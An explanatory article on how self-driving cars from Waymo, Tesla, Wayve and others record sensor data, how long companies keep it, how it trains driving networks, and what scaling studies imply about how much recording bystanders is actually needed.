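# Self-driving cars that record continuously: training data, privacy and surveillance-based business models

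## What do self-driving cars record, and where does the data go?

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. The software needs a constant picture of the road, so the car's cameras and other sensors run whenever it drives. The companies behind these cars keep part of the sensor output and use it to train the driving software, investigate crashes and check on passengers. Because the cars use public streets, they also record large numbers of people who never chose to ride in one. Waymo (2026), a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with no human at the wheel by February 2026.

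How much recorded data a driving system needs to work is a separate question from what a company gains by keeping more. Both answers depend on facts that differ between companies, and even between cars from the same company.

### Three kinds of vehicle

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver. In 2026, Waymo was carrying riders in Jaguar I-PACE cars with its fifth-generation driving system while introducing a newer vehicle, the Ojai, with the sixth.

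A customer fleet consists of privately owned cars whose driver-assistance software can send data back to the manufacturer. Tesla has the best-known customer fleet, with millions of cars. The owner controls at least some of the settings that determine what data the car sends.

Survey cars go out only to collect data. According to Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, the company mounts outward-facing cameras, and sometimes other sensors, on ordinary vehicles that outside operators own and drive. It shares the data with companies that develop self-driving software. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors* lists Waymo among the partners for Uber's planned 2026 survey fleet. Uber also wants to gather camera and sensor data through the 50,000 businesses and individuals that manage fleets on its platform, according to CBS News' *Uber looks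 to cash in on self-driving cars*. In Germany, Volkswagen's ride-service company MOIA runs survey cars with Wayve, a London developer of driving software.

Tesla belongs in all three groups because it has a customer fleet, runs robotaxis and sends out its own marked survey cars. Comparing its notices for each therefore helps show how much the recording depends on the technology and how much on who controls the car.

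### What each sensor captures

Cameras record the colour and text that the software needs to read traffic lights and road signs, and their images can also include faces and licence plates. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that Waymo's fifth-generation cars have as many as 29 cameras. Waymo says in *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* that these cameras can see details such as pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. For the sixth generation, Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

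Lidar sends out laser beams and measures their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points showing the size and distance of objects, by day or night. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and keeps working in rain and snow. Exterior microphones pick up sirens and help locate them. Satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car itself, to within centimetres in some test vehicles.

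Practice differs most inside the car. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy, last updated on 25 August, that it records cabin video during trips, but records sound only during calls with its support staff or when a rider turns on the microphones. Riders now have a reason to turn them on, because Waymo has added Google's Gemini assistant to the Ojai (Android Authority, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, 2026). An earlier Waymo help page said the microphones were never active unless someone called Support. The same page said the cabin cameras were used to check that cars are clean, find lost property, help in emergencies, enforce in-car rules and improve products. Of these purposes, only improving products could relate to teaching a car to drive.

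Tesla says in its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* that the cabin camera and microphone in its robotaxis stay off until needed, for instance when a rider asks for help. It makes exceptions for detecting whether seats are occupied and for inspecting the car after a ride. Under the terms of its invitation-only early-access programme, however, Tesla collected outside video, cabin video and sound by default.

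### Why nobody uploads everything

The volume of raw data forces every company to select. Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TURBO*, a paper on running part of a car's software in remote data centres, put the output of one camera at 590 megabits per second (Mbps). That assumes ten images a second of 1920 × 1280 pixels, and 24 bits of colour per pixel accounts for the figure. If all 29 cameras on a fifth-generation Waymo ran at this rate, the arithmetic would be:

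29 × 590 Mbps ≈ 17 gigabits per second ≈ 128 gigabytes per minute ≈ 7.7 terabytes per hour

Lidar and radar would add to this estimate, which depends heavily on its assumptions. Schafhalter and colleagues find that single cameras in public driving datasets produce between 479 megabits and 1.8 gigabits per second. At those rates, 29 cameras would produce between 14 and 52 gigabits per second. Published totals for whole cars are mostly lower. Schafhalter and colleagues use a figure of more than 8 gigabits per second, and *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) gives several terabytes per driving hour. Horváth, Markó and Unger (2026), in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite about 10 gigabytes a minute, or 0.6 terabytes an hour. Fewer sensors or some compression could explain the gap. Fewer cameras do not necessarily mean less data, however. Waymo's newest imager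 has 17 megapixels, and thirteen cameras of that size, at the same frame rate and colour depth, would produce about 53 gigabits per second.

Schafhalter and colleagues set a target of 100 Mbps for sending data from a vehicle over a 5G network. At that speed, one minute of raw video from the 29 cameras would take nearly three hours to send. Compression greatly reduces the data, but not enough to meet the target. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) allows 8 Mbps for a camera stream and 277 Mbps for a mid-range lidar, so 29 cameras and one lidar would still need about five times the 5G target.

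This limit applies to live transmission. A car that returns to a depot can transfer far more data through a cable or a removable disk, and what it transfers then depends on what the company is willing to pay to store and sort.

### One minute of driving

Continuous capture means that a self-driving car's cameras never stop, but the car need not save what they produce. The driving software uses the sensor data within a fraction of a second, and most of it has no further purpose after that.

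The car briefly keeps its latest data in a buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new frames replace old ones. Before the data is overwritten, a rule in the car's software, called an upload trigger, can select a stretch to save. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner, 2026) presents a system for running such rules on a vehicle. One example rule looks for braking in the dark. Another starts a recording when an image-recognition model finds an object such as a person or a bicycle in the frame, so a car can save a clip because a passer-by is in it. Bally and colleagues tested the rules by replaying a public dataset on a small computer, which shows how selection can work but doesn't establish which rules any company uses. They argue for selecting data on the vehicle because sorting it afterwards means storing and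 labelling too much.

The selected data goes into a log on the car's own storage. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* gives three reasons why a company cannot wipe these logs after each trip: liability rules, safety investigations and the retraining of the driving model.

The data leaves the car by several routes. Some travels by radio soon after the event. A robotaxi sends its sensor feeds live to a remote employee for guidance when its software cannot resolve a situation. Survey cars often use a slower route. MOIA and Wayve's cars write everything to encrypted disks, and staff transfer the contents to company systems and then to cloud storage at the end of a drive, according to MOIA's *Privacy Policy on Video Data Recording in the Context of Test Drives*.

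People or software then label the pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in each scene so that a model can learn to recognise them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which a trained model labels new camera and lidar data, other software checks the labels, and the results are used in the next round of training. NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware to carmakers, wrote in 2025 that developers typically train on just 10% of the data they collect because most driving is uneventful.

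The last step is deletion, but deleted data can sometimes be recovered. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, Washington Post, August 2025) traces one such recording. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S struck a couple in Key Largo, Florida, killing a 22-year-old woman. The car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot" that included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy too. For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data. In October 2024 a hacker working for them found the car's copy, still readable, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately failed to produce the data.

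### How long the companies keep it

| Vehicles | What the company collects | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Cabin video during trips; data from outside sensors, in unstated amounts | No fixed period |
| Tesla customer cars | Clips of up to 30 seconds, after a serious crash or with the owner's consent | As long as necessary |
| Tesla survey cars | Images and video from the sensors while the car is in use | As long as necessary |
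| Uber survey cars | Video, lidar, radar, location and time | As long as needed to train and improve driving models |
| MOIA and Wayve survey cars | Video of the surroundings, sometimes sound | Up to 15 years |

Waymo's policy is to keep account information, such as a rider's name, email address and trip history, while the account remains active. For other data, the company reserves the right to keep "certain information" for purposes that include settling disputes, preventing fraud and improving its products. It lists the factors it weighs in setting a retention period, including its legal duties and "legitimate business purposes", and promises to keep nothing longer than reasonably necessary. The version that Waymo (2025) published the previous November gave the purposes but not those factors. Neither version gives a number of days for cabin video or street footage, and product improvement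 has no natural end date, so a reader cannot work out when a given recording will be deleted.

Tesla collects far less from each customer car. In its *Customer Privacy Notice*, Tesla denies making continuous recordings and describes two kinds of clip that it can receive. The car automatically sends safety-event clips after a collision or airbag deployment, and Tesla links these to the vehicle's identification number. Fleet-learning clips, used to train the driving software, require the owner's consent, and Tesla states that it does not link them to the owner or the car. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* gives the size of either kind as "several MBs" and states that they are collected "only in limited scenarios". A five-megabyte, 30-second clip averages about 1.3 Mbps, well below even one compressed camera stream in the estimate above. If each of a million cars sent one such clip a day,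 the daily total would be five terabytes, somewhat less than a single 29-camera car generates in an hour of driving. Tesla does not publish how often its cars send clips.

Tesla is no more specific than Waymo about duration, and it does not extend its restraint on volume to its own survey cars. The company's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) says that these cars record images and video of their surroundings while in use and send the files to Tesla's servers, and it mentions no 30-second limit. Owner consent largely explains the difference, since survey cars and robotaxis have no private owner to ask. Tesla's rider notice describes an opt-in for cabin video and sound, but none for fleet-learning clips from the outside cameras.

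Only MOIA and Wayve give a number for how long they store data. Their notice first describes the processing as unlimited in time, then limits storage to 15 years, except for data they need for legal claims.

### Who appears in the recordings

These cars record occupants, owners and bystanders. Waymo films occupants for the whole trip, and its policy does not list turning off the cabin camera among riders' choices. Remote support staff can open that footage to check that a car is clean, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Neuman reports that in July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it.

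Owners of customer cars have the most control over the data and some responsibility for it. A Tesla owner can refuse to share clips, and can leave the cabin camera off unless a chosen feature needs it. An owner who agrees to share sound recordings, each up to a minute long, must also get the other occupants' consent. Tesla's Dashcam feature saves video to the owner's USB drive, and Sentry Mode films people who come too close to the parked car. Tesla states that it does not receive footage from either feature, so the footage belongs to the car's owner.

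Bystanders are people a car records who are not its owner, driver or passengers. They have no account or settings, and the companies do not ask their permission. Uber, MOIA and Wayve instead rely on legitimate interests, a ground in European and UK law for using personal data without consent. After being recorded, people in the UK can use a form to ask Waymo for footage from its outside cameras, and Waymo supplies about 30 seconds of blurred video for the time and place they give. Waymo must therefore be able to find at least some stored street footage by location and time. MOIA and Wayve cannot search their database for a particular person or vehicle, so someone who wants a recording found and erased may have to give them the time and place, a licence plate number, a description of their appearance and, if necessary, a photograph.

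## How does a car learn to drive from recorded video?

The neural networks that drive cars contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a network, engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output is from a right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with many examples. Recorded driving works well for this because a clip already contains many of the right answers, such as the path a pedestrian took, the angle of the steering wheel and the view one second later. Training methods differ mainly in which part of the recording they use as the answer.

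### Recognising what is on the road

Perception training teaches a network to find and identify the objects around the car. Human labellers draw a box around each pedestrian, vehicle and sign in a camera frame or lidar sweep and record what it is. The network receives the same data without the labels and predicts the boxes and object types, and training reduces the difference between its predictions and the labellers' work. This is called supervised learning because people supply the correct labels. Tesla trains its detection systems this way, using footage from its survey cars to study lane lines, traffic signals and the size and movement of objects.

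Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so companies also use software. It runs after the recording is made, so unlike the network in the car, it can use the whole clip. Suppose a parked van half hides a woman at the kerb, and two seconds later she steps into full view. The software can follow her backwards through the clip and mark her position in the earlier frame, where the car's own network might have missed her. That frame and its corrected label become a training example. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which presents a public dataset from Waymo's cars, labels the movements of other road users in this way, using more powerful models than a car could run. *LabelFormer* (2023), developed at the self-driving company Waabi, links rough detections of an object into a track and then corrects the whole track at once. Detectors trained on both its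 labels and human labels were more accurate than those trained on human labels alone.

Software can also use later footage to label earlier images of the road itself. Tesla's patent *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements* gives the example of a lane line that looks blurred in the distance or disappears over the crest of a hill. As the car drives on, its cameras record each stretch of the line from close by. Software joins the sharpest pieces into a three-dimensional line and attaches it to the first frame as a label, so the network can learn to estimate the lane's course from one image. Later footage can even reveal things that no camera recorded clearly. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents a benchmark for driving software, infers the state of traffic lights from the movement of nearby vehicles.

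Automatic labelling therefore gives companies a reason to collect clips instead of still photographs. The Tesla patent's example is a 30-second series of images, the same length as the company's limit for customers' clips.

### Copying a human driver

Imitation learning trains a network to do what a human driver did. It uses the camera video together with the car's log of the driver's steering and speed. At each moment *t* the network receives the video up to that point and outputs a steering angle ŝ and a speed v̂. Engineers compare these with the driver's actual steering angle *s* and speed *v*. A simple loss function, the formula that measures the error, is:

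loss = average over all moments *t* of [ (ŝₜ − sₜ)² + λ(v̂ₜ − vₜ)² ]

In the loss, λ sets how much errors in speed count compared with errors in steering. If the driver turned the wheel by 4 degrees and the network's output was 7 degrees, the steering part of the loss is 3² = 9. If training moves the output to 5 degrees, the steering part falls to 1. The driver's actions are the labels, so nobody has to draw boxes around objects in the video. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early Wayve system that could soon drive round the block and respond to traffic lights after staff had recorded less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge.

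A drawback of copying people is that some of them drive badly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company can see in its human driving data where assertive driving becomes aggressive, and can set a limit there.

Another problem appears only when the network takes control. During training, every frame comes from a car that a human kept in its lane, whatever the network would have done. On the road, the network's own errors change what it sees next. At 50 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the lane's direction moves about 24 centimetres sideways every second and is more than a metre off course after five seconds. Few human drivers get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, similarly warns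 that a network trained on large amounts of human driving may score very well against recordings and still drive poorly (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*).

### One network from camera to steering

Older driving systems use separate modules to find objects, predict where they will go and plan a path, with rules written by engineers connecting them. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns sensor input into driving decisions. Tesla and Wayve both build end-to-end systems.

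Elluswamy argues that engineers cannot write down what people want from a driver. His example is a car on a two-way road with a large puddle ahead. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, but a human with a clear view would go round it. To code this choice, an engineer would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to entering the oncoming lane, and both would change with the situation. Recorded video instead gives the car examples of drivers making the choice.

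The method needs a lot of data. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from all of a Tesla's cameras comes to about two billion tokens, the small units into which a network divides its input. The network must turn these into roughly two tokens, the next steering angle and the next acceleration. With so much input, a network can easily learn to act on a coincidence. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are moving. Recordings in which branches move and nobody brakes help remove this false connection, so companies want varied footage as well as a lot of it.

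Wayve begins with a long phase called pre-training. Alex Persin, who leads this work, compares it to the 16 or 17 years a person spends learning how the physical world behaves before taking driving lessons. *AI that drives change* (Welsch, 2026) reports that during pre-training the model learns how objects move, how the views from different cameras fit together and how the car's speed affects what it will see next.

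Waymo also trains its system end to end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model produces an explicit list of objects and road features in addition to proposed paths, and a separate layer of software checks every path. Waymo first trains very large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models, which can run in the car, to reproduce what the teachers do.

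The companies disagree about whether those extra checks are necessary. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Waymo thinks end-to-end models are not enough to guarantee safety at scale, while Wayve thinks pre-programmed safety rules fail in unusual situations because nobody can write rules for all of them. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's software, and Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that it was hard to see how the system reached its decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer.

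The choice between a separate planning module and an end-to-end model also affects what a company has to store. A separate planning module can train on boxes and tracks extracted from the video, so a company could in principle delete the video after extracting them. An end-to-end model trains on the video itself, so the company has to keep it for training.

### Replaying a recorded drive

Companies also test new software on old recordings, a method called log replay. Engineers feed the sensor data from a past drive into the new version and compare its decisions with what happened. The test uses the whole log, including the movements of everyone around the car.

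Replay works until the new software does something different from the original driver. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind keeps its speed and passes through the simulated one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video where the traffic doesn't react to you. The alternative is closed-loop simulation, in which each decision changes the scene, other road users respond, and the changed scene becomes the input for the next decision. Waymo uses it for reinforcement learning, in which the driving software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. This lets the software practise recovering from its own mistakes, a skill that imitation learning teaches poorly.

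The simulator also has to show the scene from places where the recording car never was. One method, Gaussian splatting, uses the recorded frames to build a 3D model of the scene out of soft coloured blobs. Tesla and Waymo report that the standard version breaks down when the simulated car moves far from the recorded route, because the cameras did not capture all the surfaces that come into view.

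### World models

A world model generates what the recording lacks. It is a neural network that produces realistic future sensor data, and Elluswamy explains that Tesla trains it on the same dataset as the driving network, with the inputs and outputs swapped:

driving network: past video → next steering and acceleration

world model: past video + steering and acceleration → next video

In training, the world model receives part of a clip and the driver's next actions, and learns to generate the frames that the cameras recorded next. To simulate a drive, engineers run the world model in a loop with the driving network. The driving network chooses an action, the world model generates what all the cameras would then see, and the driving network responds to that.

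Elluswamy points out that this training does not need good driving. A simulator also has to reproduce the consequences of mistakes, so almost any recording can be used. A company therefore has a reason to keep footage of dull or careless driving, which would add little to imitation learning but can still improve a world model.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind already trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo then adapted it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the people on it, or set the weather by describing it in words. They can also use a recorded drive in which the car gave way to find out whether it could safely have continued. The model can turn ordinary phone or dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place,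 so footage from outside the fleet is useful to the company.

*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a Wayve world model that generates video for several cameras at once and lets engineers specify the scene. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the next model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve designed it for testing end-to-end driving software. Wayve uses generated video for events that are too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions. Kendall says that world models recombine real recordings and do not replace them.

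### How a fleet chooses its clips

A customer fleet is valuable mainly for finding rare moments, which upload triggers in its cars detect from several kinds of evidence.

When a driver takes over from the software by braking or grabbing the wheel, the video just before that moment shows a possible mistake, and the next few seconds show what the driver preferred. Takeovers are imperfect evidence, since drivers also take over because they have changed their minds about where to go.

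In shadow mode, the software runs silently while a person drives and compares what it would have done with what the driver does. When Tesla first announced the method, Teslarati reported that the car would take no action and would only log the moments when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, would have acted. If a driver brakes hard where the software would have kept the same speed, the difference can trigger an upload of the clip. Elluswamy's 2025 list of Tesla's selection methods still includes constantly comparing the model's predictions with what happened. A disagreement does not show whether the driver or the software was right, so someone has to examine the clip or use the later frames to decide.

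Near-crashes show up in the car's motion as sudden braking or swerving, which is easy to detect without analysing the video. Elluswamy showed rare scenes that triggers had captured while people were driving, and argued that they would be hard to stage because the position and speed of every vehicle would have to be exactly right.

Robotaxis have no human driver whose choices can be compared with the software's, so Waymo uses another AI model, called the Critic, to review its cars' drives and flag poor behaviour. Waymo then generates a better response to the same situation, adds it to the training data, and tests the retrained software in simulation before releasing it. The company once depended heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage. It also uses complaints and comments from riders and local residents to find problems.

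Wayve collects footage from a wider range of sources, including its own drivers, carmakers, dashcams, and delivery vans run by Asda, Ocado and DPD. Software then groups similar scenes and picks out unusual ones and those the driving model handles badly. Tesla's triggers select footage in the car. Wayve's software can find things nobody thought to look for, but only in footage the company already has.

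### From one failure to a retrained model

Engineers can also request a particular kind of scene from a fleet. In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a "data engine" in which engineers train a network, deploy it, notice its mistakes, add them to the training set and start again (CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019)). A Tesla patent granted in Europe in May 2025, which names Karpathy as the inventor, explains how engineers could request scenes such as a loose tyre in the road (Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*).

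Suppose that drivers keep taking over because the software does not recognise tyres lying on the road. These are rare and come in many forms, from whole tyres to flat ones half buried in snow. The engineers have perhaps a few hundred images, which is too few to teach the main network reliably but enough to train a *trigger classifier*, a small program that only scores how likely an image is to contain a tyre. The classifier needs little computing power because it reuses the results of an intermediate layer of the driving network, which has already done most of the image analysis.

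Tesla sends the classifier to its cars wirelessly, without changing the software that drives them. The classifier scores the camera images while the car drives. When a score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7, the car uploads the image or video with data such as the location, time, speed and steering angle. Extra conditions, such as a limit of one upload every 30 minutes, can reduce duplicates. A car might hold 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

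A large fleet encounters rare events often. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla's self-driving software had gone to 1.3 million vehicles. If one in ten thousand of them passed a tyre on the road on a given day, that would be 130 sightings, though Tesla would receive clips only from owners who share them.

Reviewers discard the returned images that contain no tyre, label the tyres in the rest and add these images to the training set. Engineers train a new version of the main network on the enlarged set and send it to the cars as an update. They can then test the new version on the original failure. In one case that Elluswamy described, a Tesla passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night and the driver took over. Tesla later replayed the clip with newer software, which gave the pedestrian more room. A test like this confirms that the software has improved on one scene, but it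 is weaker evidence of how the software will handle similar scenes.

In the patent, the company's servers can also override the classifier. If enough cars report something at one location, the servers can make every car nearby send images, even if that car's classifier gives a low score, because images of a partly hidden object, such as a tyre, are still useful for training. People nearby may then appear in the uploaded images. Karpathy says the company may anonymise location data and may require users' consent. A patent does not prove that Tesla uses every part of the design, but Elluswamy said in 2025 that the company selects data with small neural networks aimed at specific scenarios.

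### Why passers-by are part of the signal

At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres every second, so it has to predict whether a pedestrian will cross instead of reacting only once she steps into the road. It learns to do this from recordings of real people. The network receives the clip up to the moment when a pedestrian reaches the kerb, and the label records whether she then crossed, waited or turned back. The Tesla patent on later frames uses the same method for neighbouring vehicles, with the path a car actually took as the label for an earlier image.

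All three companies depend on this kind of prediction. Waymo's model forecasts what other road users will do as part of choosing its own route. According to IoT Insider, Wayve claims that its system can use behaviour learned in training to judge whether a pedestrian is likely to cross or a cyclist is about to move round a parked car. Elluswamy showed an old failure in which a Tesla came too close to a pedestrian who appeared from behind another vehicle. In a replay of the scene, the newer network began to steer the car aside as soon as the pedestrian came into view.

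Waymo trains its cars to recognise police officers and deliberate signals such as hand gestures. Sirens and emergency lights differ from city to city, so the company records each new city before it offers rides there. Koopman reports in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that residents of Shoreditch complained about Waymo cars that kept reversing down their narrow street at night. Waymo's product chief said the cars had been collecting data and now avoided the area because the company had enough from it.

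A dataset with the people removed would be missing much of what the car has to learn. Predicting what a person will do depends on where she is, how she moves and sometimes her posture or gestures, but not on who she is. Blurring could hide some of these cues. Tesla tells people filmed by its survey cars that it collects the footage to distinguish between objects and does not intend to identify anyone. But a clip that shows which way a person walked will often show her face too.

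## How much recording does the training need?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the company needs about 10 billion miles of real driving data before its cars can safely drive without supervision. Owners passed that total by 4 May 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from Tesla's safety page, though this did not mean an immediate switch to driverless operation. Driving a mile with the cameras on, sending a clip to the company and keeping that clip for ten years each need their own justification. A target in miles therefore does not mean that safety depends on recording as much as possible.

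### Rare events

Ordinary driving soon teaches a network the common situations, because they keep coming up. The difficulty lies in events that most drivers never see, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a car coming the wrong way up a slip road. Suppose an event happens once per million miles and engineers want 1,000 examples of it:

1,000 examples × 1,000,000 miles per example = 1 billion miles

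Waymo's robotaxis drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, they would take five years to drive a billion miles. Tesla owners drive about 13.7 billion miles a year using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's most advanced driver-assistance software, which works out to a billion miles about every 27 days. The annual figure comes from the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt, quoted in Jin's *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают* (2026).

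| How often the event happens | Miles needed for 1,000 examples | Waymo's robotaxis | Tesla's customer fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | 100 million | 6 months | 3 days |
| Once per million miles | 1 billion | 5 years | 27 days |
| Once per 100 million miles | 100 billion | 500 years | 7 years |

The gap may narrow. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If each car kept up its present mileage, the larger fleet would drive a billion miles in a year. Tesla's own robotaxis are much further behind, with just over 10 million miles driven by December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

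At 50 million miles a quarter, an event that happens once per million miles would occur about four times a week, which fits Waymo's statement that its cars deal with "one in a million events" every week.

This is a good reason to keep the cameras running over a great many miles, but a much weaker reason to store what they record. If each example is a 30-second clip, 1,000 examples add up to a little over eight hours of video, while the billion miles of driving take 40 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour.

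A company has to upload more than those eight hours because upload triggers aren't perfectly accurate. Suppose a trigger catches every real event but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 miles, or once in 40 hours of driving. Over a billion miles, that adds a million false alarms to the 1,000 real events. The company would receive about 8,300 hours of video to get the eight it wants, and many of the extra clips would show passers-by who weren't involved in any event. The ratio is worse for rarer events, though reviewers can delete each false alarm once they have looked at it.

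Triggers can also miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. Engineers who discover one next year can search old footage for it only if the company kept the footage. This is the best argument for keeping everything, and it applies to every recording, since any of them might matter later. But keeping everything would be very expensive. A car with 29 cameras produces 7.7 terabytes of raw data an hour. At that rate, and assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, one year of Waymo's driving would produce about 62 million terabytes before compression.

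### What extra data buys

Researchers can measure how much additional data helps by training similar models on larger and larger datasets. If the error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, they use the curve to estimate how much the next batch of data would reduce the error.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The researchers took 30-second segments from nearly six million drives, removed duplicates and filtered the rest for variety. The models were given five seconds of data on the position, speed and size of each road user, along with the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no video. Each model predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once.

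The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, at seven levels of computing effort. It then described the error, L, with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training examples. The researchers estimate the values of the other letters from the results. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because people's movements are partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. Adding data to a model of fixed size helps less and less because it reduces only the third term.

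For each computing budget, C, the researchers looked for the model size and dataset size that gave the lowest error:

best N ∝ C^0.63

best D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best driving model has about 4.3 times as many weights (10^0.63) and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples (10^0.44). It is about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same computing power, so it can train on far more examples.

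Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need this much data to learn uncommon situations. Developers could respond by collecting more data or by choosing it better, and the experiments do not show which is better. But the researchers point out that dull driving, such as going straight ahead, dominates the data, and they ask whether harder scenes would let a model learn more from less data.

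Better predictions also led to better simulated driving. The researchers adapted the models to steer a car along a route and counted the scenarios in which it caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. These failures became less common as the computing budget grew, but the error curve flattened towards the largest budgets. The researchers could not tell whether the models were nearing the limit of what anyone can predict or needed more varied data.

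Waymo's fleet now covers 5.6 million miles in about ten days, but without human drivers for a model to imitate. The cars do record many other human drivers, so Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from them. They trained models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out the Waymo car's path, and then tested how well the models predicted that path. Ten miles of these logs were as useful as two to three miles of logs that included the car's own path. Footage from other sources might be less useful, because Waymo's own cars made all the recordings in this study. Even so, the result gives a company a reason to record strangers beyond avoiding them, because their driving can also help train a model to drive.

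Video gives a less encouraging picture. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end model at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of camera footage from more than ten countries. The model predicted where the car would be three seconds later, and the researchers measured how far each prediction was from the car's real position. With the error scaled so that its highest value is 1, they fitted this curve:

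error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours the error is about 0.581. The researchers estimate that reducing it by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving. A 3% reduction would take 29,000 hours and a 5% reduction 273,000. On this curve the error never falls below 0.543, so even unlimited footage would reduce it by less than 7%.

A better model could need much less footage. Naumann and colleagues' larger image network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours, 63% less data. In a simulator, however, on two motorway routes with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. The researchers attribute this partly to the shortage of examples of recovering from mistakes in imitation learning.

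Waymo's simulated driving, by contrast, kept improving. The NVIDIA model was deliberately basic and had no memory of earlier frames, so its early plateau is weak evidence about the systems that companies put on the road. A more general reason that extra footage helped so little is that the car was keeping to its lane in 92% of it.

### Choosing clips

Similarly, Musk wrote on X that only about one mile in 10,000 is useful for training Tesla's driving network, as Visconti reports in *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*. He wrote this in spring 2024, when owners had driven about 1.3 billion miles with the software. It is a chief executive's rough estimate, and he did not define "useful". The share may well be lower now, since drivers take over less often as the software improves.

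If Musk's estimate of one useful mile in 10,000 still held, 13.7 billion miles a year would contain 1.37 million useful miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 55,000 hours of video, nearly seven times the largest dataset in the NVIDIA study. The estimate supports having a large fleet, because the cars must drive 10,000 miles to find one useful mile. It also implies that Tesla could train its driving network almost as well without receiving the other 9,999.

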